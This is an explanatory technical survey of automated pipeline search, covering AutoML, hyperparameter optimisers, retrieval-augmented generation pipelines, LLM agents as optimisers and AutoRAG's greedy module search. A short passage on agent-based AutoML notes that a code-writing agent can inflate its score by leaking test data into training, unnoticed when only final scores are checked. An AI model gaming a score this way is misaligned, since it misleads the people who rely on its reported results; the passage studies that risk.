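# AutoML and AutoRAG: automated search over models, hyperparameters and prompts, and what happens when scoring is not cheap

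## What automated pipeline search does and what it assumes about scoring

Automated pipeline search builds a machine-learning system by trial. A program sets up the system in many ways, runs each version on the same questions, scores the results and keeps the version with the best score. The oldest branch, automated machine learning (AutoML), picks a prediction method and its settings for a given set of data. Newer tools run the same loop on systems built around large language models (LLMs), which take in and produce text. *AutoRAG* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) applies this search to systems that look up documents before they answer, and other tools apply it to the wording of instructions.

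A model is whatever turns an input into an output, such as a decision tree that labels a loan application good or bad, or an LLM that answers a question. Training fits a model's internal numbers to data. A hyperparameter is a setting that is chosen before training and that training doesn't change, such as how many levels the tree may have. A prompt is the text that goes into an LLM, usually instructions plus any material the model needs. A configuration is one complete set of such choices, and the search space is the set of all configurations that the search may try. A trial consists of running one configuration on the evaluation questions and scoring the output. The objective is the number that the search maximises or minimises, and the optimiser is the procedure that picks the next configuration.

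The search scores configurations on a development set of questions, and a separate held-out set serves only to check the chosen configuration afterwards. (AutoML papers usually call these validation data and test data.) The separation matters because the best of several hundred scores is partly good luck, which does not carry over to new questions.

### The search problem in formal terms

Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Auto-WEKA*, gave AutoML its standard formal statement. They worked with WEKA, a free collection of machine-learning algorithms, whose users face two choices at once: which algorithm to use, and with which hyperparameters. Researchers had mostly studied the two separately. Thornton and colleagues joined them and named the result combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation, or CASH:

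$$A^*_{\lambda^*} \in \underset{A^{(j)} \in \mathcal{A},\; \lambda \in \Lambda^{(j)}}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}\left(A^{(j)}_{\lambda},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{train}},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\right)$$

Here 𝒜 is the list of algorithms, and Λ with the superscript j is the set of hyperparameter settings available for the jth algorithm. To score one combination, the procedure divides the data into k equal parts, or folds. It trains on all the folds but one, measures the loss ℒ on the remaining fold, and repeats this until each fold has been left out once. The loss in Auto-WEKA is the misclassification rate, the share of rows that get the wrong label. The sum divided by k is the average loss, and "argmin" means the algorithm and settings with the lowest average.

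One search is enough, although the formula looks like two nested ones. Thornton and colleagues treat the choice of algorithm as one more hyperparameter, at the root of a tree. Each algorithm's own settings sit below that choice and are active only when the search has picked that algorithm. The same method works for any pipeline with interchangeable parts, including systems that Auto-WEKA was not designed for.

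Auto-WEKA's tree covers 39 classifiers and a set of methods for discarding useless columns, with 786 hyperparameters in all. Even with at most ten values per hyperparameter, that makes more than 10⁴⁷ configurations, which is too many to try. Choosing one by reputation is risky. With default settings, the best WEKA classifier on the Dorothea dataset got 4.93% of the test rows wrong, and the worst got 99.24% wrong.

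German Credit, one of the smaller datasets in the same study, shows why a held-out set is needed. It describes loan applicants by 20 attributes. The better of Auto-WEKA's two optimisers reduced the cross-validated error to 19.59% (a median over repeated runs), compared with 22.45% for the best classifier at default settings. On the 300 held-out rows, the search's choice got 28.33% wrong and the default got 27.33% wrong. That gap is only three rows, so it hardly proves that searching did harm, but the apparent gain of nearly three points had disappeared. Auto-WEKA did best on held-out data for the eleven largest datasets, which Thornton and colleagues attribute to a lower risk of overfitting when there is more data.

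### A retrieval pipeline, step by step

Many of the newer tools search over retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) pipelines, in which a system fetches relevant passages and then has an LLM write an answer from them. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, where they trained a language model further to draw on an outside store of text. Many current systems skip that training and paste the passages into the prompt.

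Take the question "Who is given credit for inventing the printing press?" It is one of the examples in Orbach, Eytan and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Hyper-Parameter Optimization Methods for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, and the material for answering it is a collection of 178,890 Wikipedia passages. A typical pipeline handles it like this:

1. Chunking cuts the documents into short pieces. Orbach and colleagues tried pieces of 256, 384 and 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with either no overlap between neighbours or an overlap of 25%. Overlap gives a sentence on a boundary a chance of surviving whole.
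2. Embedding runs each chunk through a model that returns a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. Indexing stores those lists, next to the original text, in a database that can find near neighbours fast. Many systems keep a keyword index as well. Keyword matching is good at exact names and numbers and embeddings are good at paraphrases, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, so the two cover for each other.
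4. Retrieval starts when the question arrives. The system embeds the question with the same model and fetches the closest chunks, perhaps three, five or ten of them. A chunk about Gutenberg and movable type can turn up here even if the word "inventing" appears nowhere in it.
5. Reranking, which is optional, runs the question and each fetched chunk through a slower and more exact model and puts the chunks in a new order. A passage about who owned the London newspaper presses ought to drop down the list at this point.
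6. Prompt-making joins the instructions, the question and the remaining chunks into one text.
7. Generation is the LLM's part: it takes in that text and writes the answer, with luck "Johannes Gutenberg".

The first three steps run offline, before any query arrives, and no later step can recover a relevant sentence that they leave out of the index. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a pipeline that discards very short chunks, and its evaluation checks, for every chunk size, whether the correct answer survives chunking and filtering.

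The early choices also take more computation to vary. Changing the chunk size requires new embeddings and a new index, while fetching five chunks instead of three only requires generating the answers again. Orbach and colleagues allowed three chunk sizes, two overlaps, three embedding models, three numbers of retrieved chunks and three LLMs. That makes 162 configurations, which need only 18 indexes.

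The space of 162 configurations was small enough that every one was tried, but most spaces are too large for that. *Cognify* (He, Abhyankar et al., 2025) gives an example with three LLM steps, four kinds of change per step and four options for each kind, which makes 4¹² or about 16.8 million configurations. At roughly a cent per run, trying them all once would cost about 168,000 dollars, and a budget of 100 dollars would cover 0.06% of them. These figures are for one question per configuration, and a development set of 50 questions would multiply the cost by 50.

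### Three conditions behind a cheap trial

The CASH formula takes the loss ℒ for granted. It presumes that a program can compute the loss for any configuration, as many times as the search needs it, and that a lower loss means a better system. This is the cheap-evaluation assumption, and it breaks down into three conditions that can fail separately:

- a trial is quick and inexpensive;
- scoring the output needs no person;
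- the score tracks what the user wants.

The condition about people allows human work done before the search, such as labelling the loan applicants. For one of their datasets, 75 questions about a company's product documentation, Orbach and colleagues had two subject experts produce 25 of the question-and-answer pairs. They generated the rest automatically, filtered those by hand and then reviewed the whole set. This work is done once, and every later trial reuses it. Human work becomes a problem when each new configuration produces new text that somebody has to read.

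How well the conditions hold depends on what the pipeline produces.

| Output | Quick and inexpensive? | No person needed? | Score tracks what the user wants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label from a tabular classifier | Usually | Yes | Yes, if the loss reflects what mistakes cost |
| Code checked by unit tests | The tests are; writing the code may not be | Yes, once the tests exist | As far as the tests reach |
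| Customer-support answer | Usually | Only with a stand-in score | In part |
| Long research report | No | No | No ready-made score does |

AutoML developed around tabular classification and suits it well, because the table already contains the correct labels and scoring only requires counting errors. Even here, training runs need time limits. Thornton and colleagues gave each search 30 hours and stopped any training run after 150 minutes per fold. With ten folds, a single slow configuration could still have used 25 of those hours, though few models reached the limit. The misclassification rate also treats all mistakes alike, whereas a lender loses more on a bad loan than on turning away a good customer. The lender can easily fix this by including the cost of each kind of mistake in the loss.

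Unit tests are small programs that run a piece of code on known inputs and compare the result with the known answer. They need no grader and often finish in seconds, which makes code one of the easier outputs for automated search, although a trial is still slow if an LLM spends an hour on a hard task before the tests run. Tests also don't cover everything that matters. Code can pass all of them and still be slow, insecure or unreadable, so a search that keeps whatever passes the most tests does not select for code that a programmer would want to maintain.

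For customer-support answers, running a trial is still manageable, but scoring the result is difficult. The simplest automatic score compares the answer with a reference. Orbach and colleagues used token recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the generated one. It is fast, but an answer that contains every word of the reference can also include wrong advice and still get full marks. They also used an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade the output, which needed three further LLM calls per answer. Over 162 configurations and a development set of 1,000 questions, that comes to 486,000 calls for grading alone. Neither score is a definitive measure of a good answer. Kim and colleagues concede that no single metric covers every aspect of generated text, and they average four. Tone is even harder to score. The software vendor Neptune notes on its blog that a chatbot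 can do well on factual accuracy and still sound wrong for the brand. A vendor's blog is thin evidence, but the problem is familiar from human support agents who give correct answers in an infuriating way.

Another way out is to score something easier than the answer. Red Hat (2026), a software company, published a demonstration that tests 16 configurations in a quick sweep or 144 in a full one, on 21 questions, without a single LLM call in the scoring. Its objective is

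$$\text{recall} + 0.05 \times \text{MRR} - 0.00002 \times \text{words}$$

where recall records whether retrieval found the chunk that contains the answer, MRR (mean reciprocal rank) rises as the first relevant chunk gets closer to the top of the list, and words is the average amount of text passed to the LLM. With 21 questions, finding the right chunk for one more of them adds about 0.048, as much as trimming some 2,400 words from the average prompt. So the search will accept a lot of extra text for one more hit. The trials are fast and need no grader. What the score leaves out is the answer: two configurations that fetch the same chunks in the same order get the same score, whatever the LLM goes on to write. That is a sensible trade when retrieval is the part that fails, and a poor one when customers are complaining about the replies.

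Long research reports meet none of the assumptions that automated search makes about scoring. Suppose a system takes half an hour to write a report and a competent reader needs an hour to grade it. He et al. give 50 trials as an example of a user's limited budget. At 20 reports per trial, that is 500 hours of generation, which can run in parallel on enough machines, and 1,000 hours of reading, which would take one person about half a year of full-time work. There is also no simple reference answer to score against, because two good reports on the same subject may differ in both structure and conclusions.

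### Expensive trials before generative AI

Trials required too much computation well before anyone tuned a chatbot. Neural architecture search looks for a good neural network layout, which includes the number of layers, their types and the connections between them. The direct way to score a layout is to train a network that uses it. *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) did this at a scale few others could match. A controller network proposed layouts, and the system trained each one for 50 passes through 45,000 small photographs, then used its accuracy on 5,000 other photographs to improve the controller. The search took 12,800 trials, with 800 networks training on 800 graphics processors (GPUs) at a time. The final network misclassified 3.65% of the test images, an improvement of 0.09 percentage points on the best earlier model of similar design.

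The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) says the earlier search took three to four weeks. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues say it took 28 days and give the total as 22,400 GPU-hours. The unit must be a slip, because 800 GPUs running for 28 days make 22,400 GPU-days, or about 538,000 GPU-hours. A later review, *Exploring the Intersection between Neural Architecture Search and Continual Learning* (2022), lists the figure in days. Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues' own search took four days on 500 GPUs, with faster chips and a smaller design problem.

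The computing time needed for the search then fell quickly. In *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018) noted that the procedure was wasteful because it fully trained every network, measured its accuracy and then discarded its weights. They let all candidates share one set of weights, which cut the search to under 16 hours on a single GPU. A candidate's accuracy with shared weights is only an estimate of what it would reach with its own, but in this case the estimate was good enough to find a network with a test error of 2.89%.

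In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) used an LLM to draft candidate neural networks and spent an average of 58 dollars per task over 17 tasks, with at most 320 trials each. To keep trials short, they trained candidates for 30% of the planned schedule and stopped them after an hour of GPU time. Training time still limited the search, since 37.6% of the successful runs used at least 95% of that hour.

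Even with such savings, full training runs of the largest models take too much compute to repeat at will. In *AutoML in the Age of Large Language Models*, Tornede, Deng and colleagues (2023) estimate that tuning ten hyperparameters for GPT-3, an LLM from 2020, would take more than eight years. They assume at least 100 trials, following a common rule of thumb, and a month per training run on a thousand GPUs. They add that the score available during this first stage of training is only a proxy for how well the model will do on the many tasks people later give it. Searches over RAG pipelines and prompts avoid this training by leaving the LLM's weights unchanged and varying what surrounds the model, but they have to run the model once for every question in every trial.

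## Choosing a search method for models and hyperparameters

The optimiser selects which configurations to try. The standard methods predate generative AI and differ mainly in how much they use the results of earlier trials. The right choice depends on how many trials the budget allows, whether similar configurations get similar scores, and whether a trial's early results help predict its final score.

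### Grid search and random search

Grid search takes a short list of values for each hyperparameter and tries every combination. It is easy to run, and its results are easy to interpret because each value is tested with every combination of the others. But the number of trials grows quickly with the number of hyperparameters. Five values for each of six hyperparameters make 15,625 combinations. Grid search is the right choice when the whole space is small, like the 162 retrieval configurations that Orbach and colleagues searched exhaustively.

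Random search draws each hyperparameter's value independently at random from its range and stops when the budget runs out. It often beats a grid of the same size. The standard argument for it, which James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio gave in 2012, is that usually only a few hyperparameters affect the score much, and nobody knows in advance which ones.

Suppose a model's accuracy depends heavily on its learning rate (how much each training step changes the model's internal numbers) and hardly at all on a second setting. A three-by-three grid search uses nine trials to test only three learning rates, three times each, whereas nine random draws test nine different rates. With six hyperparameters, a three-value grid needs 729 trials and still tests only three learning rates. Random search has less of an advantage when a setting has only a few possible values, such as a choice between three LLMs,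 because random draws can't add a fourth.

With random search, the chance that at least one of *n* trials lands among the best 5% of the search space is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 64% for 20 trials and 95% for 60, however many hyperparameters there are. This only helps if the best 5% of configurations perform well enough to be useful. Random search doesn't use earlier results to choose later trials, but this also means that all the trials can run at the same time.

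### Bayesian optimisation with a Gaussian process

Bayesian optimisation uses the earlier trials to choose the next one. Its classic form fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a score μ for every untried configuration, along with a standard deviation σ that measures how uncertain the prediction is. μ stays close to the known scores near configurations already tried, and σ is small there but grows further away.

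The procedure is a loop:

1. Run a few random configurations and record their scores.
2. Fit the Gaussian process to all the results so far.
3. Compute, for each candidate configuration, how much it can be expected to improve on the best score yet.
4. Run the candidate with the highest value, add its result, and go back to step 2.

The quantity in step 3 is the expected improvement. If *Y* is the unknown score of a candidate and *y*\* is the best score so far, then

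$$\text{EI} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\, Y - y^*)\right] = (\mu - y^*)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu - y^*}{\sigma}$$

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal curve. Scores below *y*\* count as zero, because the search keeps the best configuration it has and loses nothing but the trial.

Suppose the best accuracy so far is 0.80. Candidate A has a predicted accuracy of 0.81 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and candidate B has 0.78 with 0.05. The search runs B because its expected improvement is 0.0115, compared with 0.0108 for A. B will probably score below 0.80, but it has a fair chance of a large gain.

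All this assumes a smooth response, meaning that a small change in a setting makes a small change in the score. That is mostly true of learning rates, but a choice between three embedding models has no natural measure of distance. Settings that exist only for some algorithms are a further problem. In *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026) had to give their Gaussian process a flattened search space in which every hyperparameter is always present, and then ignore the ones that didn't apply to the chosen algorithm.

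Expected improvement can also be used to decide when to stop a search. The user sets a threshold, the smallest expected gain in score that justifies another step, and the search ends once no candidate exceeds it. Both candidates above are worth running at a threshold of 0.01, but neither is at 0.012. Vu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Stopping for Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization*, studied this rule for searches that can pause a training run after any epoch (one pass through the training data) and resume it later. When the threshold was low, the rule tended to stop too early, because an epoch that falls below the threshold can still reveal that a later one is worth running. When the threshold was high, the rule mostly did about as well as a more elaborate one that looks two steps ahead. They credit Xie and colleagues with a version for complete trials, which a pipeline without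 training would need.

### TPE and its two densities

The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) models how good configurations and the rest are distributed, rather than predicting the score from the configuration as a Gaussian process does. It sorts the trials by score, splits them into the best fraction γ and the rest, and fits a probability density to each group, *l*(*x*) to the best and *g*(*x*) to the rest. It then draws candidates from *l* and runs the one with the highest ratio *l*(*x*)/*g*(*x*).

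That ratio is expected improvement in another form. By Bayes' rule, and given the way TPE splits the trials,

$$\text{EI}(x) \;\propto\; \left(\gamma + (1-\gamma)\,\frac{g(x)}{l(x)}\right)^{-1}$$

which rises whenever *l*/*g* rises, so TPE never has to predict a score.

Take 20 trials of a decision tree with γ at a quarter, so that five trials count as good. Three of those five have a depth between 6 and 10, compared with three of the other 15. In that range *l* is 0.6 and *g* is 0.2, a ratio of 3. Depths from 11 to 15 account for one of the good trials and six of the others, a ratio of 0.5. The formula makes the first range three and a half times as promising, and the next trial will probably fall there. (A real TPE uses smooth curves in place of bins.)

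This counting works for categories as well as numbers. It also handles a tree of choices like Auto-WEKA's, because TPE can fit the densities for a random forest's settings using only the trials that used a random forest. Basic TPE treats each setting separately, so it can miss a pair of values that work well only together.

TPE needs enough trials to form two groups. Optuna, a widely used open-source library, runs ten random trials by default before using either TPE or its Gaussian process. With this default, a user who selects TPE but has a budget of ten or fewer trials gets only random search.

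### Successive halving and Hyperband

The methods so far save money by choosing trials well. Successive halving saves it by cutting trials short. It starts many configurations on a small training budget, keeps the best fraction, gives the survivors more, and repeats. With 27 configurations, a full training run of 27 epochs and a third surviving each round, the schedule is:

| Round | Configurations | Epochs each | Cost in epochs |
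|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 1 | 27 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 27 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 4 | 1 | 27 | 27 |

The total is 108 epochs if every survivor restarts from scratch, compared with 729 for training all 27 models in full. If the program saves each model and resumes training it, the total drops to 81.

Successive halving saves training time by relying on early scores, so it drops a configuration that ranks tenth after one epoch even if that configuration would have finished first. One with a low learning rate can easily be dropped this way because it makes slow but steady progress. Hyperband reduces this risk by running successive halving several times with different starting budgets. In this example, it would start 27 configurations at one epoch, 12 at three, 6 at nine, and 4 at the full 27. These 49 configurations would take 423 epochs in total, compared with 1,323 if all of them were trained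 in full. BOHB, a variant of Hyperband, replaces the random draws with proposals from a model similar to TPE.

Successive halving can use the number of training rows as its budget instead of epochs. Rodrigues and colleagues tested this with a search that used the equivalent of about six full trials, compared with 40 for the other methods. On the vehicle dataset, it reached 79.3% accuracy on held-out rows, compared with 73.5% for a default configuration, but on satimage it reached 89.3%, about two points below the default. Whether the search beats the default depends on how well a configuration's score after training on a few rows predicts its score after training on all of them.

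A pipeline built from fixed pretrained models has no training curve, because a trial trains nothing and the answers don't improve as it runs. Early stopping therefore lacks its usual signal. The nearest substitute is a score on a few of the questions, which has its own problems.

### How much the choice of method matters

| Method | What it needs from the objective | A sensible choice when |
|---|---|---|
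| Grid search | Trials cheap enough to cover every combination | The space is small, or the user wants to see the effect of each setting |
| Random search | Many trials, and nothing else | Trials can run in parallel, or nobody knows which settings matter |
| Gaussian process | A fairly smooth response | Trials are costly and most settings are numbers |
| TPE | More trials than its random start uses up | Settings are a mix of numbers, categories and conditional choices |
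| Successive halving, Hyperband | An early partial score that predicts the final one | Each trial trains a model |

On ordinary tables, the differences are small. Rodrigues and colleagues ran three of these methods on eight classification datasets, five times each, over the same search space. They also scored one fixed default, a random forest with 100 trees. The figures are the best cross-validated accuracy so far, in per cent:

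| Trials | 1 | 5 | 12 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default configuration | 88.7 | 88.7 | 88.7 | 88.7 |
| Random search | 83.7 | 88.2 | 89.2 | 90.0 |
| TPE | 86.7 | 88.7 | 89.5 | 90.1 |
| Gaussian process | 86.3 | 88.3 | 89.3 | 89.9 |

After 40 trials, the three search methods are within 0.2 points of each other, and TPE needed five trials just to match the default configuration. On held-out rows, the default and tuned configurations were statistically indistinguishable on seven of the eight datasets. The exception was vehicle, where random search reached 82.4%, almost nine points above the default. It therefore makes sense to score a sensible default first and then search anyway, since nobody can tell beforehand which datasets will benefit from tuning.

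The method matters far more when much of the search space is unusable. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, tuned 14 hyperparameters of a small language model, with five minutes of training per trial and 24 hours per search. The objective was validation bits per byte, which measures how well the model predicts unseen text (lower is better). TPE lowered it from about 0.991 to 0.9768, while random search reached only 0.9873. Random search did worse mainly because 56% of its configurations ran out of GPU memory and crashed, since it doesn't learn to avoid models that are too big. TPE's density for bad configurations soon covers that region, so only 11% of its trials crashed.

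### Tabular AutoML in 2025 and 2026

AutoML tools for tabular data now combine several of the models they train instead of keeping only the best one. *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026) describes how Auto-sklearn searches over combinations of preprocessing and fairly simple models, then combines the predictions of several models in a greedy ensemble. It builds the ensemble one model at a time, each time adding whichever trained model most improves the ensemble's validation score, so models that score lower on their own can still contribute. AutoGluon does the same with a wider range of models, including neural networks, but doesn't search over preprocessing.

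The benchmark *TabArena* (2025) compared 16 of the models that such tools use, running them on 51 datasets. This took about 25 million training runs and roughly 15 years of computing time. For years, the safe choice for tabular data had been gradient-boosted decision trees, a long series of small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. In TabArena, recent neural networks matched or beat them, as did tabular foundation models on small datasets.

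Tabular foundation models can make the search unnecessary. Such a model trains once, in advance, on a huge number of tables. Given a new table, it takes in the labelled and unlabelled rows together and predicts the missing labels in a single pass, with no further training and no hyperparameters to tune. Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues (2026), in *TabPFN-3*, trained such a model only on synthetic tables. On TabArena, a single pass of it beats every other model, including tuned and ensembled ones. A version that uses extra computation on each prediction outperforms the strongest setting of AutoGluon 1.5 in a tenth of the time.

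Search is still useful on harder data. *Beyond IID* (2026) tested 11 models on 142 datasets, and open-source foundation models were the best or competitive on datasets of up to 100,000 rows. Tuned trees and neural networks won on larger data and on grouped data, where the model has to work for hospitals or countries absent from its training data. The case for search is weaker on large data than on grouped data, because two of the three foundation models did not run above 100,000 rows and the benchmark substituted the scores of an untuned random forest. The benchmark also tested TabPFN-2.6 rather than the newer TabPFN-3. Grinsztajn and colleagues found that, on tables of up to a million rows and 200 columns, TabPFN-3 beats boosted trees tuned for eight hours.

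The same benchmark shows how a score that is quick to compute can mislead, even on tabular data. An investigator looking for fraud among past payments can test a model on a random sample of them, but a bank that wants to stop future fraud has to test on payments later than any in the training data. If the bank uses a random sample, its search will favour models that exploit information from the future, and every score will be too high. The two cases share the same data and loss and differ only in how the rows are split, and no optimiser can correct for the wrong split.

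### Language models as optimisers

An LLM can also serve as the optimiser, since it was trained on a great deal of advice about machine learning. Given the task description and the scores so far, it can propose the next values to try within a fixed search space. More ambitiously, it can act as an agent that edits the training code, which expands the search space to anything the code can express.

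The best-known agent of this kind is *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026). The agent edits one file, which defines a small language model and its entire training procedure. The program then trains the model for exactly five minutes on one GPU and measures validation bits per byte. The agent keeps the change if this number falls, and otherwise discards it and tries something else. This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night. The code for data preparation and scoring is in a separate file, which the agent may not edit.

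This objective suits automated search better than almost any other, because the score arrives in minutes, needs no human grading and closely tracks the goal of this stage of training, which is to predict unseen text. Counting per byte keeps the comparison fair when the agent changes how the model splits text into tokens. The five-minute limit favours whatever learns fast on that particular GPU, and with hundreds of experiments against one validation set, some of the measured gains will be due to luck. Even so, the gains carried over to a larger model. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together cut the larger model's training time by 11%. Karpathy suggested doing the same with any metric that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate", a condition the method depends on.

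Some critics replied that this was just AutoML again. Karpathy answered that older methods such as neural architecture search were useless by comparison, because here an LLM writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments. The study by Ferreira and colleagues puts that to the test, since the model they tuned was autoresearch's own. Each result is an average over three runs:

| Optimiser | Bits per byte (lower is better) |
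|---|---|
| LLM adviser, fixed search space (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 0.9873 |
| Code-editing agent (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9814 |
| Code-editing agent (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9770 |
| TPE | 0.9768 |
| Hybrid of CMA-ES and Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

The LLM adviser did worse than random search when it could only adjust a fixed list of hyperparameters. A strong model that could edit the code matched TPE, a method from 2011. The best result came from a hybrid of an LLM and CMA-ES, a classical optimiser that keeps an average configuration and a spread around it, and shifts both towards the better trials. On 30% of the trials, the LLM receives that average and spread and may replace the proposal from CMA-ES. In one case CMA-ES proposed a batch size of 61, and the LLM changed it to 64, which suits the hardware, and switched to an attention pattern that uses less memory. The hybrid did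 worse than CMA-ES alone when a smaller LLM handled 80% of the trials. These results come from one task with three runs per method, and the models date from early 2026, so the ranking may already have changed.

Other comparisons of LLM advisers disagree, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in the number of trials and the starting point. Rodrigues and colleagues found that their adviser's high first score came from the default configuration, which the program had run before calling the LLM. The LLM's own proposals then raised cross-validated accuracy by 0.40 points but did not improve accuracy on held-out rows. When random search started from the same default, it matched the adviser within five trials.

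*Prior or Feedback?* (2026) reports a contrasting result. On the task of adapting neural networks that approximate physical equations, an LLM with 20 trials beat TPE with 25 in five of six comparisons, and TPE's median error was about twice as high. Ten of TPE's trials were its random start, which left only 15 for it to apply what it had learned. The LLM's prior knowledge therefore mattered more than it would in a search of several hundred trials.

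*AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan et al., 2026) sets an even smaller budget of five tries on each of 30 tasks from real research code. On a scale where 0 matches the starting configuration and 1 matches the published result, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.41 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.31, while random search scored −0.03 and TPE scored −0.11. The scoring favors the agents, though, because it counts only the fifth try, even if an earlier one was better. Anyone using random search in practice would keep the best of the five.

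With a large budget and a clear target, agents can now outperform people. Prime Intellect, an AI company, set agents to reduce the number of training steps a language model needs to reach a given validation loss. After some 10,000 runs and 14,000 GPU-hours, the agents reached it in 2,930 steps, compared with the human record of 2,990. That is only a 2% improvement for a lot of compute, but people had already worked hard on this contest. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents also outperformed human researchers on a more open problem, how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. These agents proposed and ran their own experiments.

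An agent that writes code can also raise the score in ways that TPE cannot, such as by letting test data leak into training. *A Framework for Assessing AI Agent Decisions and Outcomes in AutoML Pipelines* (Du, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 papers on agent-based AutoML. All 23 judged the agent by the final score and none systematically measured whether its individual decisions were sound, so a leak that raised the score would look like success.

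### How efficiently agents choose experiments

The comparisons above mix two skills, choosing an experiment and carrying it out. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates them. The model under test only designs experiments and draws conclusions, while a second, fixed agent writes and runs the code. The benchmark has eight unpublished tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model, and each attempt gets 40 hours on one GPU. Under the same conditions, 24 human experts worked on the tasks, at least two per task, and the best human attempt on each task set the standard for the models.

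The compute multiplier is the computing time an expert needs to reach a certain score divided by the time the model needs, so if the expert takes 40 GPU-hours and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs, including salaries. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, while the quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled about every 15 months.

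The agents' experiments are still mostly a clever form of the search described in this section. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions. The less efficient runs mostly tuned a known recipe, the more efficient ones mostly combined known parts, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real gain from luck. Those experts measured early how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, by contrast, rarely repeated an experiment.

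Models are getting better at predicting an experiment's result without running it, which is what a surrogate model does. Jaffe and Sherburn had them predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from each experiment's description and the earlier results in the same run. The best predictions have closed about half the gap between repeating the last score and the best accuracy that random variation allows.

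In all of these runs, the agents had a clean score to aim at, and scoring typically took under ten minutes. Jaffe and Sherburn made a second version of four of the tasks that hid the metric. The agents knew that a score existed but not how it worked, and they could no longer check their progress against it. The multiplier fell by more than half for both models, from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.06 for Opus 4.5, though with four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. In almost every run with the metric hidden, the agents built their own test set. Opus 5.0 often used public data similar to what it guessed the hidden questions would be. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and the scores it got this way often predicted the real ones poorly.

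## How AutoRAG and later tools search a retrieval pipeline

A retrieval pipeline, unlike a single classifier, produces results that can be checked partway through, such as the passages it has fetched. AutoRAG uses these intermediate results to configure one step at a time, which takes very few trials. Most later tools search all the steps together, because the best choice at one step often depends on what the other steps do.

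AutoRAG dates from October 2024, and its published experiment used LLMs that are now out of date. It is still the clearest worked example because Kim and colleagues reported the score of every option they tried.

### AutoRAG's greedy search

AutoRAG divides the pipeline into nodes, one per step. Each node contains several modules, which are different ways of doing that step. All the modules at a node take the same kind of input and return the same kind of output, so the program can swap one for another. The strategy is the rule for choosing between them. It specifies which metrics count, how to average them and, optionally, how much speed matters.

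The search goes through the nodes in pipeline order. At each node, it runs every module on the previous node's output and keeps the one with the best score. This is a greedy search, since it never revisits an earlier choice.

Some steps are hard to score by themselves. Query expansion, for instance, rewrites the user's question before the search. One module takes a question about the capital of the country where the telephone's inventor was born and splits it into three simpler ones, which can't be judged until they are used in a search. AutoRAG therefore runs each expansion module with the same retrieval module and scores the passages that come back. Similarly, it scores prompt-making modules by the answers a fixed LLM gives to their prompts. If the first node has *m* modules and the second has *n*, trying every pair takes *m* × *n* trials, while this shortcut takes *m* + *n*.

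However, the scores now depend on the fixed module. HyDE, another expansion module, has an LLM write an imaginary passage that answers the question, then looks for real passages with a similar embedding. If the fixed module at the retrieval node is a keyword search, HyDE's score may well understate how good it is.

### What AutoRAG found on 107 questions

The documents in the experiment were 423 research papers about AI, cut into chunks of 512 tokens. GPT-4 helped to write 107 questions and answers from 13 of the papers, and people reviewed them. The modules allowed 4 × 7 × 2 × 9 × 2 = 1,008 different pipelines. The greedy search needed 24 module evaluations:

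| Node | Modules | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query expansion | 4 | No expansion, 0.652 | Splitting the question, 0.589 |
| Retrieval | 7 | Hybrid of keywords and embeddings, 0.696 | Embeddings alone, 0.522 |
| Adding neighbouring passages | 2 | Adding them, 0.700 | Leaving them out, 0.668 |
| Reranking | 9 | LLM-based reranker, 0.838 | Small sentence-transformer, 0.732 |
| Prompt-making | 2 | Passages in order of relevance, 3.85 out of 5 | Best passage repeated at the end, 3.79 out of 5 |

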